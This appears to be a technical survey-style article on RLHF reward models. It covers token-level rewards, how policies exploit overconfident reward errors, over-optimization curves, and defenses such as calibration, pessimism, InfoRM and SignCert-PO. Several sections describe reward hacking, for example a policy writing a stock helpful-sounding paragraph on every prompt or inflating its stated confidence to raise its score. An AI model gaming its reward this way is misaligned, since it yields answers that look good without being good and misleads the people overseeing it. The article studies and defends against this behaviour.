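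Averaging the token rewards when training the reward model doesn't solve this. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked Claude 2 to make minimal edits to rejected responses, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that scores each response by the average of its token rewards. Adding a constant to every token's reward doesn't change the difference between two responses' averages, so the labels don't determine the zero point, even though the total reward in PPO depends on it.

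Their policy beat a fixed reference model 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary RLHF. A policy trained on the same edits with one reward per response won 51.2%, so most of that gain came from the edited data. The margins of error were 1.8 points. Token rewards did help PPO reach its best performance in half the time.

### Token rewards that add up to a response's score

Newer methods avoid the length problem by making the token rewards add up to a fixed total. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model so that its score after each token predicts the final score of the whole response. A token's contribution is the change in this prediction:

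$$d_k=r(x,y_{0\ldots k})-r(x,y_{0\ldots k-1})$$

If the scores after each of three sentences are 0.5, −1 and 2, the sentences contribute 0.5, −1.5 and 3, which add up to the final score of 2. Splitting the response into more tokens doesn't change this total. An ordinary reward model can't provide these contributions, because its training loss uses only the score at the last token.

Nikulkov adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss. One brings each intermediate score closer to the final score, and the other brings neighboring scores closer together. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was given only the first half of each response, the penalties raised its accuracy at picking the better response from 51.1% to 84.7%. Accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the error and partly recovered over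 the correct numbers that followed.

These contributions measure how much each token changes a forecast, which can differ from the token's quality. If clumsy openings usually lead to bad letters, the first clumsy sentence lowers the score a lot, and later ones lower it less because the model already predicted them. The forecast also depends on which policy will write the rest of the response. In PPO, Nikulkov used the model as both reward model and critic, and matched the quality of a standard setup with 27% less peak memory.

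*S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides each sentence's reward among its tokens using weights that add up to 1, so splitting the reward among more tokens doesn't increase the total. A network learns the weights while the policy trains, without any labels for tokens. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that DPO's implied reward for a whole response is also a sum of rewards for its tokens.

Another approach measures how much each token affects a process reward model's score. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how the score would change if an empty token replaced each token in turn. Policies trained on these estimates needed a third to a quarter as many steps to match the best accuracy of policies trained on final answers alone. The method doesn't yet account for whether a token raised or lowered the score. Because its rewards depend on the process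 reward model's scores, they also carry over any mistakes that model makes about what matters.

Dense rewards can also take more computation than their benefits justify. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward that scores each step of a solution by generating several continuations from it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this beat standard GRPO after the same number of updates, but the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. The dense reward finished 7.8 percentage points behind standard GRPO with equal training time and 14.3 points behind with equal tokens. A discriminator like TLCR's doesn't need these continuations, because it can score every token in a single pass over the finished response.

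## How policy optimization exploits an overconfident reward

Whatever scale a developer chooses for the reward, training makes high-reward outputs more common. That includes outputs whose reward is high only because the classifier is wrong, so a mistake that affects one output in a thousand before training can affect most outputs afterwards.

### How much one error can gain

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1:

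$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To prove that no other policy π does better, take logarithms, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, leaves

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

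The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

Suppose that all outputs for a prompt are equally good and should have a logit of 0, but the classifier gives one of them a logit of 8. The reference model writes that output once in 1,000 samples. At β = 1, its weight is 0.001 × e⁸, or 2.98, while all other outputs together have a weight of 0.999. The best policy therefore writes the overrated output 2.98/(2.98 + 0.999), or 75%, of the time. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it subtracts only 4.6 from the objective, while the expected reward rises by 6.0.

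A developer could easily miss the error before training the policy. If the logit refers to beating a fixed response, the classifier gives the output a 0.9997 chance of winning when the true chance is 0.5. This adds 0.0005 to the expected calibration error on the reference model's outputs but 0.37 on the trained policy's outputs, although the classifier hasn't changed. Errors of this size are plausible because logits can grow without limit when the classifier's training labels are separable.

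The next table shows what happens if the developer rewards the probability of winning instead of the logit, or changes β.

| Reward | β | Factor applied to the overrated output's odds | Its share of the best policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 2,981 | 75% |
| Logit | 4 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| Probability | 1 | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| Probability | 0.05 | about 22,000 | 96% |

The probability can't exceed 1, so the error adds only 0.5 to the reward. At β = 1 that has little effect, but at β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.5/0.05 = 10, larger than the 8 that caused the problem in the first row. Keeping the output's share below 1% would require a β of at least 0.22. A bounded reward therefore limits the damage only if β isn't small compared with the reward's range. The Preference As Reward experiments used a bounded reward with β = 0.005, at which the best policy would produce the overrated output almost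 every time. Policies trained that way avoid such errors only if training stops well short of the optimum or never finds them.

A policy learns only from outputs it samples, so it finds a rare output that the classifier overrates only by chance. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of being that output, a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of including it. But if the classifier overrates a phrase that fits many prompts, the policy has many chances to find it. Because the policy uses the same weights for every prompt, it can learn the phrase on one prompt and use it on the rest.

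### When calibration protects

Errors can also mislead a developer who does no training and just picks the output with the highest score. Suppose eight drafts of a cover letter all have a true value of 0, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the eight scores will average 1.42. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. The expected shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

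The curse arises because a score can be unbiased without being calibrated. A score is unbiased if outputs with a true value of v have an average score of v. It is calibrated if outputs with a score of s have an average true value of s. Suppose the drafts' true values now have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are as large as before. Half the variance in scores is then error, so drafts that score 2 have an average true value of only 1. On average, the best-scoring of eight drafts has a score of 2.01 and a true value of 1.01.

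*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for this overstatement, for systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, and κ_K is the average maximum of K standard normal draws. For the eight drafts, this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.42, or 1.0. An acceptance rule can increase the overestimate. Suppose a change makes the system worse by e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The change looks like an improvement only 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53e on average.

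Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. For the drafts, this means halving every score. The same draft still has the highest score, but that score no longer overstates its value.

Calibrated probabilities need no such adjustment when outputs are drawn independently from the distribution on which the classifier is calibrated. Suppose a developer draws several outputs this way and picks the one with the highest score. Because the draws are independent, each output's chance of being good depends only on its own score. If the top score is 0.95, the chosen output is good 95% of the time, however many outputs the developer drew.

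Best-of-N sampling usually breaks this condition, because all N outputs answer the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 90% of outputs score 0.9, and all of those are good. On hard prompts, 10% of outputs score 0.9, and none of those are good. All other outputs score 0 and are bad. Across both kinds of prompt, 90% of the outputs that score 0.9 are good, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated. But the best of 16 outputs scores 0.9 on nearly every easy prompt and on 81% of hard ones, so only 55% of the selected outputs with that score are good.

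Calibration within each prompt would solve this problem, and the best KL-penalized policy would preserve that calibration. That policy multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so the share of good outputs at each score stays the same.

Actual training, however, changes the probabilities of many outputs together. Suppose 99% of the outputs that score 0.99 are good, and the other 1% are copies of a stock paragraph that sounds helpful whatever the question. The policy can write good answers only to prompts it can solve, but the paragraph scores 0.99 on every prompt. Updates that make the paragraph more likely on one prompt also make it more likely on others. If the policy ends up writing it everywhere, the average reward is 0.99 but none of the outputs are good. Training has moved probability between outputs with the same score, and the classifier is still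 calibrated on the original data. This needn't happen in practice. The math judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed well calibrated through 100 steps of training.

A stronger property than calibration would protect the policy even here. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) considers a reward that equals each response's expected true reward given all the preference data. A policy chosen from the same data has no other information about the true rewards, so its expected true reward equals its expected measured reward, whichever responses it favors. Loosening the KL limit can therefore never lower the expected true reward. This property requires the right expectation for every response, not just the right average at each score. It also depends on correct prior assumptions about how true rewards vary. Ordinary reward models, which developers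 fit by minimizing a loss, have no such guarantee.

### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens with ordinary reward models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its choices, and then optimized policies against those. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the reward used for training kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, their formula for the gold reward is

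$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gold reward is back at its starting level when d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the standard. The formula fitted much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact shape.

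Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model in which the responses' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

A policy with a KL limit of K can do about as well as picking the best of e^K samples. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so we can't use them to identify the best of many more than that. Once K exceeds ln M, the data contains no more information to guide optimization, so the right KL limit grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

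To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons it had labeled. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The square root of ln M explained at least 97% of the variance in peak gold reward when the labels contained no noise, though ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. In either case, more data helped slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of ln M by only 40%.

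An imperfect reward leads to a decline when its errors favor the outputs that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a harmless case, in which the reward is too high by the same amount on every output. This reward is badly miscalibrated, but it ranks outputs correctly, so best-of-N sampling works as well as it would with the true reward.

For best-of-N, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at quantile u of the scores for a prompt, so Q(0.99) describes outputs that score higher than 99% of the others. The average true reward of the selected output is

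$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

The factor N u^(N−1) gives the top scores more weight as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of the selected outputs come from the top 1%. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated on average while its errors in that 1% determine the result. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can decline only if Q decreases somewhere.

Whether choosing the highest-scoring of many samples improves the output depends on the errors in the reward model's scores. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, taking more samples keeps improving the selected output. If very large errors are more common, as in some heavy-tailed distributions, the highest scores eventually contain almost no information about quality, and the selected output is no better than a random one. If bad outputs have noisier scores than good ones, the selected output can be worse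 than a random one even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where selection failed, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also induced a failure by withholding the question from a reward model called Tulu, which scored 256 answers to each of 500 math problems. Accuracy peaked at N = 64 when Tulu received both question and answer, but at N = 4 when it received only the answer, and in the latter case had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256.

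Best-of-N is a mild form of optimization because it can multiply an output's probability by at most N. Best-of-64 would return the overrated output from the earlier example about 6% of the time, rather than 75%. Researchers usually calculate its KL divergence as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.2 for N = 64. Reinforcement learning can reach a much higher KL divergence. In a summarization experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. Over the same period, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs fell toward 50%, the accuracy of random guessing.

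### When outputs claim to be confident

Many reward models overrate confident wording. This confidence differs from the classifier's probability because it is part of the text that the classifier scores. A response can state "Confidence: 9" and still get a low reward.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2025) tested how stated confidence affects rewards. They added a confidence rating to the end of each response in pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, using 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. The prompt asked for this rating. The table shows how often ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, gave the first response in each comparison the higher score.

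| Comparison | Times the first response scored higher | Times the second scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer against bad answer, no ratings | 2,737 | 231 |
| Good answer with high rating against the same answer with low rating | 2,884 | 89 |
| Bad answer with high rating against the same answer with low rating | 2,598 | 374 |
| Good answer with low rating against bad answer with high rating | 1,198 | 1,754 |

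The last row shows that a few words about confidence could outweigh the difference between a good and a bad answer. A policy trained on these scores can raise its reward by claiming more confidence, without improving its answers. In line with this, Leng and colleagues found that language models stated high confidence more often after RLHF than before it.

They tried two corrections. The first trains the reward model further, so that high ratings raise the scores of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating, scores the remaining text, and adjusts that score r̂ to

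$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where r̄ is a running average of rewards and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1 above the average, claiming a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and claiming 0.1 subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 below the average, the signs reverse.

On grade-school math problems, a Llama model that reasoned step by step had a calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.26 after ordinary PPO. The first correction reduced it to 0.19 and the second to 0.15, and accuracy rose slightly with both. But the second correction treats an above-average reward as a sign that the answer is right, so if the reward model overrates a wrong answer, the policy gets extra reward for stating high confidence in it.

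Correcting a bias toward long responses can make a model's wording more overconfident. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty for each token. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have judged the penalty a success.

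Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test outputs can show whether a correction to the reward removed a bias, moved the policy toward another bias, or went too far, even if the developer knows the true reward of every test output. The correction's effect depends on which outputs the policy writes after training, and the test set may not contain them. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to establish that it had worked. They recommend optimizing against the corrected reward from at least two starting policies, then measuring how length, stated confidence, flattery and correctness change.

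### Ensembles and pessimism

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and distrust outputs that they score very differently. Suppose three models give the overrated output logits of 8, 0.3 and −0.2. Using the lowest score removes the incentive to produce it. A milder method subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between the scores. Both methods will give some good outputs too little reward, and neither offers protection if all three models give the overrated output similarly high scores. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work that found this last problem in practice.

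Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply pessimism without an ensemble. They assume only that the true reward has a known correlation with the measured one on the reference policy's behavior, and they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption. In tests on five simulated control problems, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference policy. But the guarantee doesn't cover behavior that the reference policy never produces, because the correlation carries no information about it. A developer also has to choose the correlation without knowing the true reward.

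*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling, proves a limit that helps show when pessimism is warranted. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, even a perfect selector can gain at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations on average, or 2.9 for N = 64. If the selected outputs' scores exceed the average by 5 of these standard deviations, much of that gain must be error.

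### Smaller scores and compressed features

Other defenses change how developers train the reward model. Hong and colleagues penalize extreme scores, which limits how much the policy can gain from any one error. At β = 1, reducing the overrated output's logit from 8 to 4 lowers its share from 75% to 5%. Halving every score would do the same, but that is equivalent to doubling β and would also weaken the reward for real improvements. The penalty is better than a larger β only if it shrinks errors more than it shrinks real differences. There is some evidence that it does. Hong and colleagues' reward models predicted preferences better than ordinary ones on new prompts, on responses from new models, and on both together, and rescaling alone can't explain this because it doesn't change which response scores higher.

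*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the information that reaches the reward. Its reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each response into a short list of numbers. Training favors compressions that help predict the preferred response and penalizes any other information they retain, which should remove features that have little to do with preference.

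The compressed features also help detect exploitation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward were far from the starting policy's responses in this compressed space, while normal responses stayed close. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to that distance. They also suggest stopping training when the share of outliers rises.

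On helpfulness prompts, a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and lost 13.9%. It also beat policies trained with ensembles. But GPT-4 both judged these comparisons and identified the exploitative responses. A standard reward model with a KL penalty sometimes did better than InfoRM. On harmlessness prompts with a Qwen model, InfoRM without the distance penalty won 29.7% of comparisons against the standard model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%.

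Both parts of the method have a weakness. Compression keeps whatever predicts the labels, including length if longer responses usually win. The distance penalty discourages any response unlike the starting policy's, even if it is better.

### Discounting fragile updates

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and change how much the policy learns from each output. In Dr. GRPO, an output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

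Their method, SignCert-PO, measures how easily the sign could change. The smallest change in the weights of the reward model's last layer that would reverse the sign of advantage A is

$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\lVert h-\bar h\rVert}$$

where h stands for the output's features and h̄ for the group's average features. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, with ε chosen for each batch. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is 1 unit from the group's average features and the other is 10 units away. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.04, the first keeps 92% of its advantage and the second only 20%. If Δ is smaller than ε, the advantage changes sign.

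The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to human-written ones. The ensemble consisted of three smaller reward models. AdvPO is designed to be pessimistic about responses whose features are rare in the reward model's training data.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
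| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble with disagreement penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

Ordinary training left the instruction-following policy worse than when it started, but training worked very well for the largest summarization model, where SignCert-PO added little. The ensemble improved instruction following but made summaries worse. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was small or had little training data. Ono and colleagues used the gold model's judgments to choose each method's settings, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. SignCert-PO didn't prevent a collapse at β = 0.001, so it doesn't replace the KL penalty.

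The method also can't catch a bias that the reward model applies consistently, though it can catch unreliable judgments about unusual outputs. An output's advantage is the product of the reward weights and its feature difference h − h̄. Δ divides this advantage by the norm of h − h̄, so only the direction of the difference matters, and Δ is large whenever an output differs from its group mainly in features with large positive reward weights. If the reward model mistakenly gives a large weight to response length, a padded response will have a large Δ and keep its full advantage.

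### New labels on the policy's own outputs

The most direct defense is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. In the earlier example, the overrated output would appear on average once in 1,000 samples from the reference model. After training, it would appear about 750 times. The error is then easy to find, and people who compare the output with others will quickly show that it isn't better.

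According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), work by Gao and colleagues indicates that repeated retraining slows over-optimization but helps less with each round. One reason may be that correcting one error leads the policy to exploit the next one more. Suppose a second output also has a logit that is 8 too high, but the reference model produces it only once in 10,000 samples. While the first error remains, the best policy at β = 1 produces the second output 7% of the time. Once new labels have corrected the first error, that share rises to 23%, and the developer needs another round to correct the second error.

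New labels also can't correct a bias that the judges share, such as a preference for long or confidently worded answers. If judges prefer confident answers even when the answers are wrong, the policy will win more comparisons by sounding sure, and the reward model's win probabilities may still be perfectly calibrated.
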